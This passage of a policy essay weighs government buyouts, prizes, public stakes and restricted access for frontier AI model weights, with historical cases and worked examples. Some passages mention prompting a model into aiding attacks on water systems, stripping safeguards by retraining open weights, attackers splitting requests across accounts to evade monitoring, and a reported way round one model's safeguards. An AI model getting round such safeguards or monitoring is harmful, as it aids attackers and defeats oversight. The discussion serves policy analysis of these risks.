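An inventor earns nothing extra from customers who would have paid more than the price, or from researchers who learn from the invention. The markup roughly compensates the inventor for these benefits. To set it, Kremer collected estimates of what inventions return to society and to their owners. Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied 17 innovations and found an average return of 56% a year to society, against 25% to the companies. Ishaq Nadiri's survey found a social return close to 50%, and Manuel Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners estimated 270%. Kremer concluded that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company, even at monopoly prices.

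Kremer then estimated the deadweight loss. He assumed that what people will pay for a drug rises in proportion to their income, and used American household incomes to calculate what a company charging everyone the same price would earn. The deadweight loss came to a quarter of the company's profits and its customers' gains combined, so pricing at marginal cost would raise the ratio from 2 to 2.5. He also allowed for copycat research. Mansfield had found that competitors imitated 60% of a sample of patented innovations within four years, at about two-thirds of the original cost on average. Kremer guessed from this that a quarter of research spending goes on wasteful duplication. If the other three-quarters produces all the benefit, the ratio for original research is a third higher, or 3.33. To be cautious, he mostly used a ratio of 2.

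These figures are a weak guide to AI. They compare yearly rates of return, which give the ratio of social to private value only when the benefits last for many years. If the benefits last forever, 56% a year is worth about 2.2 times as much as 25%. But if a $100 investment pays out just once, after a year, society gets $156 and the company gets $125, a ratio of only 1.25. Frontier models, which soon face better competitors, are closer to the second case. A new model also takes much of its revenue from slightly older ones, and society gains only the improvement.

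Other considerations favour a large markup. Scientists and programmers can use one model to produce much new work, and its developer collects little of the value. Kremer's point about copycat research may also fit AI well. Several companies each spend huge sums training similar models, and this would be less profitable if one of the models were free.

### Related patents and rigged bids

A buyout can hurt inventors who have not sold. If the government made one antidepressant free, the patent on a similar drug would lose much of its value, and companies that foresaw this would invest less. Kremer would let the owner of the older patent auction it again alongside the new one. A single draw would decide whether both become free or each goes to its highest bidder. A winning bidder then has to buy only if the competing drug also stays under patent, so companies don't lower their bids for fear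 of a free competitor. Nobody has to judge whether the two drugs are substitutes, because adding an unrelated patent to the draw does no harm.

Inventions that people use together cause the opposite problem. Suppose two patents are worth $1 billion each separately and $10 billion together. If companies expect the government to make both free, they will bid about $9 billion for each, because whoever buys one can use the other for free. The government would then value the pair at $18 billion. An inventor could exploit this by splitting one invention into several patents. Kremer therefore proposes that the government buy such patents as a set. If the owner refused, the government would offer to buy only one of them, and an inventor who had sold one would have to wait before selling another that is used with it.

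Kremer thought collusion was perhaps the scheme's chief weakness. An inventor can bribe a company to bid high, and if the government sells only one patent in ten, the company will probably never have to pay, but the inventor receives the inflated price either way. Kremer would base the price on the third-highest bid, so that an inventor would have to bribe three companies. Bidders would have to disclose financial ties to the inventor, and the inventor could not buy the patent back. If the agency suspected a company of overbidding, it could sometimes skip the random draw and make the company buy the patent at the price it bid.

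He also suggested capping the payment. One cap would be a multiple of the drug's yearly revenue before the buyout. Another would be total sales after the buyout, multiplied by an official estimate of what each dose is worth to society.

### Daguerre's secret and Whitney's cotton gin

Kremer found two early cases of governments buying out inventions. In 1839 France bought the daguerreotype, the first practical form of photography, from Louis Daguerre and the son of his late partner, Nicéphore Niépce. Daguerre had tried and failed to sell the instructions, either to a single buyer for 200,000 francs or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each. François Arago, a scientist and member of parliament, then took up his cause.

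In France the government bought a secret, although Kremer describes the purchase as that of a patent. Daguerre's *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing* (1839) reprints a speech in which the interior minister told the Chamber of Deputies that the invention "does not admit of being secured by patent", because anyone who learned the method could use it. The government therefore had to check what it was buying without revealing the secret, as a government buying model weights would have to do. Daguerre explained the process to Arago in confidence and gave the government a sealed description. Arago tested the process, vouched for the papers and kept the method out of his report to the Chamber. He was also the leading advocate of the purchase, so he was not a neutral inspector.

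The inventors first asked for 200,000 francs, and the minister said offers from foreign rulers justified the price. They settled for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Daguerre and 4,000 for Niépce's son, with half to continue to their widows. Within months Daguerre's manual had appeared in a dozen languages, and others soon improved his lenses and chemistry.

Kremer thinks the free release probably helped, but he admits that nobody knows what would have happened without it. He also warns that a free technology can draw people away from a better one that costs money. In England, William Fox Talbot patented a different process and charged high fees, and photographers abandoned it for Daguerre's. But later photographers made prints from negatives, as Talbot had. A free frontier model could similarly draw people away from a better paid one.

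South Carolina bought an invention and then tried to get its money back. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds, in 1794, but planters copied it and juries in Georgia would not rule against them. According to Olmsted's *Memoir of Eli Whitney, Esq* (1846), Whitney and his partner asked South Carolina for $100,000 in December 1801 and accepted $50,000, with $20,000 due at once and the rest over three years. Within two years the legislature had annulled the contract, suspended payment of the remaining $30,000 and sued for the return of what it had paid. It cited doubts about the patent and conditions Whitney had allegedly not met. Kremer calls these pretexts "rather flimsy" and says the state also had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed its decision in 1804.

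North Carolina and Tennessee paid Whitney according to how much his cotton gin was used. North Carolina taxed every saw in a gin at two shillings and sixpence for five years, and Tennessee charged 37.5 cents a saw each year for four years. Whitney considered North Carolina's payment the most generous he received, given how little cotton the state then grew.

Kremer concluded that governments are more likely to cheat inventors than to overpay for useless inventions. Two cases are not much evidence, but an AI developer would be wise to insist on full payment before publication, because afterwards it would have nothing left to withhold. It would also want a much higher price. Daguerre and Whitney sold cheaply because they could not stop others from using their inventions, whereas the leading developers already earn billions of dollars from models they keep closed.

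### An illustrative purchase

As an illustration, suppose that bids imply a private value of $6 billion for a frontier model. With a markup of 2, the government pays the developer $12 billion. It publishes nine models in ten and sells one in ten for $6 billion, so it recovers an average of $600 million per model and its expected net outlay is $11.4 billion.

The $11.4 billion is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to the developer, but raising it through taxes discourages some work and investment. If each tax dollar costs the economy a further 30 cents, the loss is $3.42 billion. Since only nine purchases in ten lead to publication, each publication must yield over $3.8 billion in benefits, net of any harm from misuse, to be worthwhile. These benefits come from people whom the old price kept out and from follow-on innovation. Lower bills for existing customers don't count, because the developer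 gives up the same amount.

On Kremer's figures, wider access alone would not justify the buyout. If the model is worth $12 billion to society at its old price, eliminating a deadweight loss of a quarter of that would add $3 billion. Follow-on innovation would have to add at least another $800 million, and more if publishing the weights did any harm.

This leaves aside incentives, which are Kremer's main reason for the markup. With a markup of 1, the government would pay $6 billion, and publication would need to yield only $1.8 billion. The other $6 billion makes the developer more willing to sell and encourages the training of future models, but it doesn't make the purchased model more valuable. The 30 cents is also open to dispute. Kremer cites the economist Louis Kaplow, who argues that a government can adjust income tax to raise more money without such a loss. If Kaplow is right, publication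 is worthwhile whenever its benefits exceed its harm.

### Would the auction work for model weights?

Kremer wrote that his auction would not suit industries that have too few bidders or where patents do not protect inventions well, and frontier AI has both problems.

A company bidding for a drug patent can read the patent and the clinical trial results. Model weights are secret, and a bidder given a copy to examine could keep it. Bidders could learn a good deal by using the hosted model, and independent experts could inspect the weights in a secure room, much as Arago tested Daguerre's process. But bidders would find it harder to judge how cheaply they could run the model or how well it would respond to further training.

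The winner of a random sale would get much less than a patent buyer does. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect most weights, because a largely automated process, rather than a human author, determines the numbers. The winner would have to rely on a contract and secrecy. The seller might keep a hidden copy, and its staff would still know how to train a similar model. Companies would therefore bid less than for an exclusive right that courts enforce against everyone.

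Few companies have the chips and staff to make full use of a frontier model, and most of them compete with its developer or own part of it. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic. These shareholders would gain from a high buyout price, but excluding them might leave too few bidders for the third-highest bid to be a reliable guide to the model's value. A random sale could also give Anthropic's best model to Google, for example, which would reduce competition and leave another company responsible for keeping the weights safe. The government could restrict the auction to companies with good security, but this would leave even fewer bidders.

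Kremer's rule for substitutes could be expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar models, so publishing one would reduce the value of the others. If all three joined the same draw and bids valued each model at $6 billion, the government would have to offer $36 billion, although the second and third models would benefit the public little once the first was free. If it bought only one, the other two companies would lose money from a sale they had no part in.

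The auction would also have to be quick. Kremer suggested that the government might wait several years before buying a drug, so that bidders could see how well it sold. But Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* describes frontier models as losing value within months. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the British government's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. If the gap is similar for other abilities, a buyout would give the public those abilities about half a year before open-weight models caught up, and the auction and a safety review could use up most of that time.

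Publishing the weights might not bring the price down either. Kremer shows that an inventor who can make a product much more cheaply than anyone else can sell the patent and keep charging the monopoly price. In the earlier example, if no other company could serve a customer for less than $60, the developer could take the government's money and still charge $60. This is probably a smaller problem for AI, because many cloud companies already compete to run open-weight models.

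### Adding misuse to the price

Kremer's markup does not account for misuse, and neither did the price South Carolina paid for the cotton gin. The National Archives' *Eliki Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin* explains that the machine made cotton so profitable that planters' demand for enslaved workers grew enormously. The number of slave states rose from six in 1790 to 15 in 1860. South Carolina's purchase may have added little to this harm, since planters were already copying the gin. The relevant risk of a buyout is the marginal risk, meaning the harm that publication adds to what people could already do with other tools. That risk could be much larger for a model whose weights are still secret.

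An auction would not reveal this risk, because a company that means to keep the model closed bids according to what it can earn and has no reason to consider what criminals would do with a public copy. The most valuable models may also be among the most dangerous. Companies would pay a lot for a model that finds flaws in their software, so a fixed markup would reward its developer especially well for a sale that gives attackers the same ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that open release can perpetuate a model's flaws and biases.

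The government could subtract the expected harm from its offer. Suppose publishing the $6 billion model would bring $5 billion in new benefits, before subtracting any harm, and the other assumptions stay the same.

| Expected harm from publication | Offer to the developer | Benefits minus harm | Net benefit needed to cover the cost of taxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 billion | $5 billion | $3.8 billion | Worth publishing |
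| $1 billion | $11 billion | $4 billion | $3.5 billion | Worth publishing |
| $3 billion | $9 billion | $2 billion | $2.8 billion | Not worth publishing, but the developer would sell |
| $7 billion | $5 billion | A loss of $2 billion | None would be enough | The developer refuses |

The developer will sell for anything above $6 billion, so the sale goes ahead as long as the expected harm is below $6 billion. But publication stops being worthwhile once the harm reaches $1.8 billion, so a government that adjusted only the price could buy and publish a model it should have left alone. It needs to decide separately whether to publish, and it should do so before paying if publication is the only purpose of the purchase. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system of release, based on demonstrated safety and the risks in context, which the government could use to make that decision.

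Subtracting harm from the price would also give developers a reason to make their models safer to publish, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But nobody can estimate the harm as exactly as it appears in the table, and a small chance of a disaster could outweigh all the ordinary benefits. The government could buy the weights and wait to publish them until similar open models appeared, but publication would then add less benefit as well as less risk.

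### Paying according to use

In industries where an auction would not work, Kremer suggested that the government pay for each unit people buy after the buyout, at an official estimate of the benefit to the average user. Shavell and van Ypersele (1998), in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights*, analyse rewards of this kind. In their model, an inventor knows how much people will pay for an invention, but the government knows only the range of possibilities. A fixed reward avoids the deadweight loss that a patent causes, but unlike a patent it pays no more for a brilliant invention than for a mediocre one, so either can be better depending on the case.

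Shavell and van Ypersele show that letting the inventor choose between a patent and a reward is better than offering patents alone. Suppose the government sets the reward at the lowest social value in the range of possible inventions. Inventors who would earn less than that from a patent take the reward, and the rest keep their patents. The government never pays more than an invention is worth, and the public avoids the monopoly price on the rewarded inventions. If the government can also observe sales, it can pay more for inventions that prove popular. It can then judge an invention after people have used it, whereas the inventor had to guess its value before investing.

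Software is one of their examples, but the government could not easily measure the use of open-weight models. Nobody can count what people do with a downloaded model on their own computers the way North Carolina's sheriffs could count the saws in a cotton gin. The government could ask cloud companies how much they run the model for customers, but the developer could then invent customers. Shavell and van Ypersele saw the same danger with medicines: a company might buy its own pills if the reward for each pill exceeded the cost of making it. If serving a customer costs $10 a year and the reward is $30, the developer earns $20 from every fake customer. A payment based on use would also pay the developer the same amount whether the model helped a doctor or a fraudster.

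Galasso, Mitchell and Virag (2014), in *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts*, find that the best policy in their model often includes some kind of buyout, even when sales can be faked. The government in the model uses sales under the patent and again after the buyout, when competition sets the price. In the earlier example, it would see two million customers at $60 and three million at $10, so it would know that the extra million people each value the service at between $10 and $60. With AI, newer models would probably take customers away between the two observations, so the government could not tell how much of the change was due to the lower price.

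In *Perfecting Patent Prizes*, the law professor Michael Abramowicz argues that Kremer's auction, Shavell and van Ypersele's rewards and two other schemes all have serious flaws, and he doubts that anyone will find a perfect formula. He would give an agency a fund to reward companies that had reduced the monopoly effects of their patents, and let it decide how much each deserved. The agency would wait a long time before awarding the prizes, and companies that needed money sooner could sell their claims to investors. Abramowicz thinks this could work even if the agency judged badly, as long as nobody could predict which way it would err.

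Delaying payment would let the agency take account of a model's harms as well as its benefits. But if a developer had published a dangerous model, the agency could at most refuse to pay, and the model would still be public. Developers would also have to trust a future government to pay, and South Carolina broke its promise within two years.

### Prizes for new open models

A government can also offer a prize for an open-weight model that does not yet exist. Before training begins, the developer agrees to publish the weights, so the government doesn't have to value a secret or buy out a successful product. The European Union has gone furthest with this idea. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced on 19 June that a group led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. According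 to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, the single winner gets time on European supercomputers and must train an open-weight model with at least 400 billion parameters. The EU's earlier competition, which Tilde and others won, set a minimum of 30 billion, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

This is a competitive grant rather than a prize, because the EU chose the winner for its plans and provides the computing time before anyone knows how good the model will be. A prize pays only for results. CSET's *Prize Competitions and the Genesis Mission* counts it as an advantage that the competitors bear the risk of failure. But few organisations could afford to train a frontier model in the hope of winning, and a prize large enough to tempt them would have to be in the billions.

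Most existing prizes are far smaller and pay for something else. ARC Prize, a private contest in which AI systems try to solve unfamiliar video games, made a $37,500 award in 2026 for open-source solutions. The Office of Senator Booker's *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* describes a bill for federal prizes that would reward solutions to scientific problems, with at least $1 million per prize and at least $10 million for breakthroughs in cancer. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, got useful open software from a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in code. Four of the systems were free to use by August 2025, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). But the contestants could build on existing language models and did not have to train a frontier model.

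A prize also needs a clear target, but a rigid target can exclude good work. Kremer gives the example of a $1 million Rockefeller Foundation prize for a gonorrhoea and chlamydia test that had to be 99% accurate and cost less than 25 cents to make. A slightly less accurate test that was much cheaper and faster would have won nothing. Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test without making it much more useful. A government could keep some of its tests secret and judge the finished model partly on how well it served real users. It could also make publication depend on a safety review and pay the developer even if the model failed the review, so that nobody lost the prize by reporting a danger.

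## The case for public ownership or controlled access without publication

Buyouts and compulsory publication would both make the weights available to everyone. Other proposals would give the public more power over frontier models without necessarily publishing the weights. Some supporters of these proposals want democratic control of the AI companies and a share of the profits. Others think frontier weights are too dangerous to publish, whoever owns them. Both groups could accept a model that the state owns or supervises and that people can use only under certain conditions. But they may disagree about publication, because some supporters of public ownership want public models to be open.

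### Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% stake

The most detailed plan for public ownership comes from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues, as advocates of compulsory release do, that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, but he wants developers to compensate the public with shares. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax of half their stock on the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund.

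According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would be due 90 days after the bill became law. It would cover any company that takes in at least $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics, and smaller companies once they reached that size. Companies would have to separate their AI operations from their other businesses, so the public would receive half of Google's AI business, for example, but none of its other businesses.

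A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the members would include representatives of labour, privacy and public safety, as well as experts in AI safety. The commission would use its shareholder votes to block harmful decisions and promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

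*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates the fund's value from current share prices. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, initially $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. The senator's office adds that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but if they lost half their value, the annual payment would also fall by half.

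The payments could also weaken the commission's control. Fast-growing technology companies rarely pay large dividends, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to about 39% after five years. That may be too few votes to block a shareholder resolution, which a 50% stake can do.

The bill would change who owns the companies and, in part, who controls them, but its summary lists no duty to publish weights or offer anyone new access. The commission could push for either, though its mandate gives it reasons both for and against publication, which might help competition and harm public safety. Roll Call (2026) judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Opponents such as The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argue that the bill would take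 private property unconstitutionally.

The left is also divided over the plan. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) would go beyond 50%, and argues that executives who predict mass job losses can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that employers want AI to replace skilled work with cheaper, less skilled work, and that a change of owner would not stop this. A dividend would not improve the quality of people's jobs, and although the commission could tell an AI company to stop selling certain products, it would have no say over how most employers used the rest.

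### Voluntary stakes

The Trump administration has discussed a much smaller transfer. *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies*, The Next Web's summary of a report by the news site NOTUS, traces the idea to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who suggested it to Trump in early 2025. Companies would give the government shares voluntarily, and the proceeds might pay for a dividend to every household. Trump told reporters in June that this would be like a partnership with the American public. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* adds that Altman met Bernie Sanders and supported the general principle, but not a 50% stake.

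In July, reports put the proposed government stake in OpenAI at 5%. Moon (2026) reported in Engadget that Altman wanted the other leading companies to give the same share. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House at that point, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). No deal appears to have followed. The idea also has opponents close to the president. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had warned against nationalisation and used that phrase for Senator Sanders' version.

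A 5% public stake in OpenAI would fund only a small dividend. At the $850 billion valuation reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), the stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If the government paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. The stake would also give the government little formal control, and it would not change who could use the models or download the weights.

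American Action Forum's *AI* notes that Congress would first have to set up a fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to sell them and spend the money. The administration has already taken stakes in other companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, count more than 20 such deals since the start of 2025. They doubt that a gift of shares is really voluntary when the government also awards the company's contracts and enforces competition law against it. OpenAI's decision in June to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request partly supports their doubt.

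### Public models and public laboratories

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims of raising money and influencing how AI companies behave, but would use a separate policy for each. Taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use, would raise the money. To influence companies, governments would build and run their own models, which private developers would have to match or beat to win customers. Nathan Sanders and Schneier call this an AI Public Option.

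Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss public researchers trained on a public supercomputer and published in September 2025. They admit that it does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance tests, but they rate it far higher for transparency and respect for copyright. Such a model would do little to lower the price of frontier models, but it could serve people with simpler needs, such as the third million in the earlier example, who were priced out. The government could publish its own model without forcing private companies to give up theirs.

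Two months later, in an essay on Schneier on Security, they went further. If investors conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot make money, they want the US government to take over the companies and run them as national laboratories. Congress would oversee the research, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Staff would receive civil service pay, and the government would not rescue the investors. The most important models could then become "open, transparent and responsive to the demands of the public". This plan would change ownership and control and widen access. It leans towards publication, although they don't promise to release weights. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that taxpayers who bail out the industry should own it afterwards.

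Waiting for a company to fail would make the purchase cheaper. The weights would be among the bankrupt company's assets, and the government could judge their value from other buyers' offers, without an auction like Kremer's. But the government would then have to pay for every new model itself. So far, investors have not rejected these companies. Nathan Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that both companies filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

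In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman urges the government to act without waiting for a collapse. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that a few rich men cannot be trusted with it, whether their warnings about human extinction are sincere or a sales pitch. After readers took his October column for a bailout plan, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. He suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. His plan would give the state both ownership and control. His argument for seizing the companies is also an argument against publishing the weights, because if AI is a weapon of mass destruction, the state should keep them secure.

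Nationalisation is no longer a fringe proposal. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology executives in June that its supporters had the momentum.

| Proposal | Ownership | Control | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% tax paid in stock | A public fund receives half the shares | A commission can block decisions | No required change | No required change |
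| Voluntary 5% stake | The government receives a small share | Little formal change | No required change | No required change |
| Separate public model | The state owns the new model only | A public body runs the new model | The public gains another model | Likely for the new model only |
| Failed companies become national laboratories | The state | The state, with oversight by Congress | Public service | Favoured, without a firm commitment |
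| Seizure without payment | The state | The state | The state decides | The state decides |

### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

The safety argument against publication applies to a national laboratory as much as to a private company. Suppose that a month after a model's release, someone finds a way to prompt it into helping with attacks on water systems. A developer that hosts the model can search its records for people who used the method and cut them off. It can also change the safeguards for every user the same day and, if that fails, withdraw the model.

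If the weights are public, the developer cannot see who is exploiting a flaw in the model. It can publish a repaired version, but attackers can keep using the old one, because withdrawing the file from the developer's website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, add that safety tests of the original model reveal little about modified versions. People will retrain the model (sometimes to remove its safeguards), merge it with other models and connect it to software that can act on its own, and nobody has to test the results before using them.

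A host's controls have drawbacks and gaps. Monitoring means that a company or government keeps records of what people ask, and a patient attacker can spread suspicious requests over many accounts to avoid detection. The power to withdraw a model also left Fable 5's customers without a service in June. Published weights can't be recalled, which benefits a business that wants a dependable model. So being unable to reverse publication is not always bad. It matters most when people must decide whether to publish before they know how dangerous the model is.

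### The value of waiting

Suppose publishing a new model would matter for only six months, because similar open-weight models will be available after that. Publication would bring $2 billion in benefits every three months. There is a 25% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case criminals using public copies would do $6 billion of harm every three months. Three months of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous.

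| Decision | Net result if harmless (75%) | Net result if dangerous (25%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Publish now | $4 billion | −$8 billion | $1 billion |
| Test for three months, then publish only if harmless | $2 billion | $0 | $1.5 billion |
| Publish now and recall after three months if dangerous | $4 billion | −$4 billion | $2 billion |

Publishing now is better than never publishing, but waiting is better still, because the chance to avoid a disaster is worth more than three months of benefits. If the government could recall the weights, it should publish at once and withdraw them if the tests found a danger, but it cannot, so the option in the last row is impossible. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out this reasoning in 1974 for irreversible choices such as building on wilderness.

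If the danger is less than 20% likely, the government should publish at once, because waiting would give up too many benefits. Between 20% and about 33%, publishing at once still has a positive expected value, but waiting has a higher one. Above about 33%, publishing at once is worse than never publishing.

The value of waiting also depends on how well the tests detect dangerous models. If they revealed nothing and the government published anyway after three months, the expected benefit would fall to $0.5 billion, so delaying without serious testing would be worse than publishing immediately. If the tests caught a dangerous model half the time, the expected benefit would be the same whether the government waited or published immediately.

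Developers and officials can also abuse the argument, since someone can always ask for one more test. A law could deal with this by setting a deadline for the decision and a default outcome if none is made by then. If the default were to keep the weights secret until someone proved them safe, many would never be published, but automatic publication could lead a slow or underfunded agency to release a dangerous model by accident.

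### Tiers, approved users and secure custody

Restricted access reduces the cost of waiting. If approved users could get $0.5 billion in benefits from the model during the three months of testing, the expected value of waiting would rise from $1.5 billion to $2 billion. Some of those users could also help with the tests.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of models. Models for learning would be deliberately limited in ability, and anyone could download them. Models for research and business would be more capable, and their users might have to register, prove their identity and accept monitoring. The most capable models would never be available for public download. Approved organisations would use them for stated purposes, and the host would keep records and could cut off their access.

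An official would assign each model to a tier based on its abilities, autonomy, field of use, intended purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply. A developer could not, for example, get a powerful hacking model into the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want an independent body to certify the tiers, because developers would otherwise judge their own products and legislators would be slow to update fixed thresholds.

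The thresholds would still need constant revision. If the top tier is defined as models near the frontier, models will drop out of it as better ones appear, even if they are no safer than before. If it is defined as models with particular dangerous abilities, it will include more and more models, eventually even open-weight models that people already have. Restricting a model protects the public only while similar abilities are hard to obtain elsewhere.

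The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software in the spring of 2026. A private developer that chooses the users can favour its own customers and investors. Under a public scheme, officials could publish the conditions for access and let a hospital or university appeal against a refusal. They would also have to settle who can stop a release, which was unclear in the dispute over Fable 5. According to the Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to a way round that model's safeguards.

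Some researchers need the weights themselves to study the model's internal workings or test how easily its safeguards can be removed. A public body could keep a copy in a secure facility and let them work there. The US Census Bureau already does something similar with confidential records. Approved researchers analyse the records in secure rooms, and staff check the results before releasing them. Limiting the speed of the facility's outgoing connection would also make the weights harder to steal. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to copy, and Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data for this reason in 2025. But a second copy gives spies another target, and a public agency may not protect it as well as the developer does.

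A stored copy could also protect customers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments that support AI companies should ask for escrow, in which a third party holds essential material in case the company fails. They could also require continued service for critical public uses. These arrangements could keep a hospital's system running without giving anyone else the weights.

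A government can combine any of these measures with delayed publication. It could release the weights after a fixed period, once software companies have fixed the flaws the model can find, or when equally capable open-weight models appear. Elon Musk's xAI voluntarily published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, a year after launching the model. The disadvantage is that the public gets an old model. Open-weight models are only months behind, so after a year's delay few people would gain much from publication except historians and researchers who want that particular model.

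### Atomic energy as a precedent

The United States has taken over a whole field of invention before and kept much of it secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the civilian Atomic Energy Commission control of the wartime nuclear programme. The commission owned the uranium and plutonium that could fuel a bomb and nearly all the plants that produced them. Information about making weapons or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment someone produced it, even outside the government, unless the commission decided it was safe to release.

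The Act also banned patents on inventions useful only for making nuclear fuel or atomic weapons, and cancelled existing ones. An invention with other uses could keep its patent for those uses. Inventors had to report relevant discoveries to the commission, usually within 60 days, and could ask a special board for compensation. Enrico Fermi and colleagues in Rome had patented a way of slowing neutrons that turned out to be essential to nuclear reactors. The government agreed to pay $300,000 for it in 1953, seven years after the Act.

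This shows that American law can combine public control with compensation and still keep information secret. It also suggests how a restricted system might loosen. In 1954 Congress wanted a nuclear power industry, so it let private companies build and run reactors under licence and gave more of them access to secret information.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker on enforcement. A country that stole a bomb design still needed uranium or plutonium, which took huge factories to produce, whereas a thief can run stolen weights on rented chips. Even the bomb's design did not stay secret for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime programme, gave it to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

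Frontier models are also harder to divide into civilian and military parts. The law could cancel a patent for weapons and leave it valid for other uses, but the same weights can help a programmer fix software or help a criminal attack it. A rule that treated all weights like bomb designs would stop much ordinary work. Restricted access to hosted models, with safeguards that vary by user, is therefore a better fit than the blanket secrecy of 1946.

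### A government that profits from the companies it regulates

Public ownership could make the government a weaker regulator. If a new safety rule reduced the value of the AI companies by 10%, the senator's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and every American's annual payment would fall by about $100. Politicians would then have a reason to oppose even a good rule. Nathan Sanders and Schneier point to Norway, whose public fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that these stakes have not made the companies greener, and that dependence on oil money has held back the Norwegian government's climate policy.

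The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. But that revenue goes into the general budget, where few voters would notice if it fell. A cheque labelled as coming from the AI industry would make voters' own financial interest in its success obvious.

Kalash proposes holding the shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate AI companies or buy from them. The fund's voting rights would be capped or suspended, and the companies would remain subject to competition law, liability and safety rules. These safeguards would reduce the conflict of interest but remove most of the democratic control that the senator wants. A government can have a passive fund that shares the profits or an active one that influences the companies, but an active fund brings back the conflict. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public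 Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes, but those benefits are easier to claim for an active fund than for a passive one.

The American Action Forum also warns that if the government owned a half stake in OpenAI and in its rivals, it would gain from higher prices across the industry and might not want the companies to compete hard. American law already forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competing companies for much the same reason. But someone who thinks the companies are racing too fast might welcome a shareholder able to slow them all down. Bernie Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

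If the aim is only to share the gains, a tax avoids most of these problems, and ordinary safety laws can apply to companies whoever owns them. The case for public ownership is stronger where laws cannot specify in advance what a developer should do, because a voting shareholder can intervene in individual decisions.

### Political control and concentrated power

Huddleston and DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, worry that a government might use its influence to make a company's model avoid criticism of the president, or to search users' conversations for information it could not otherwise collect. The administration has already used its buying power to press an AI company. Early in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk when it refused to change its terms to allow certain military uses of its Claude models.

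Keeping the weights secret makes this danger worse. If a government distorted a model whose earlier weights were public, people could compare the two versions or keep using the old one. With a hosted model, they might not know it had changed. A legal ban on political interference, like the one Kalash recommends, would help only if outsiders could check whether officials obeyed it. An independent auditor with access to the model's weights and instructions could check this without publishing either.

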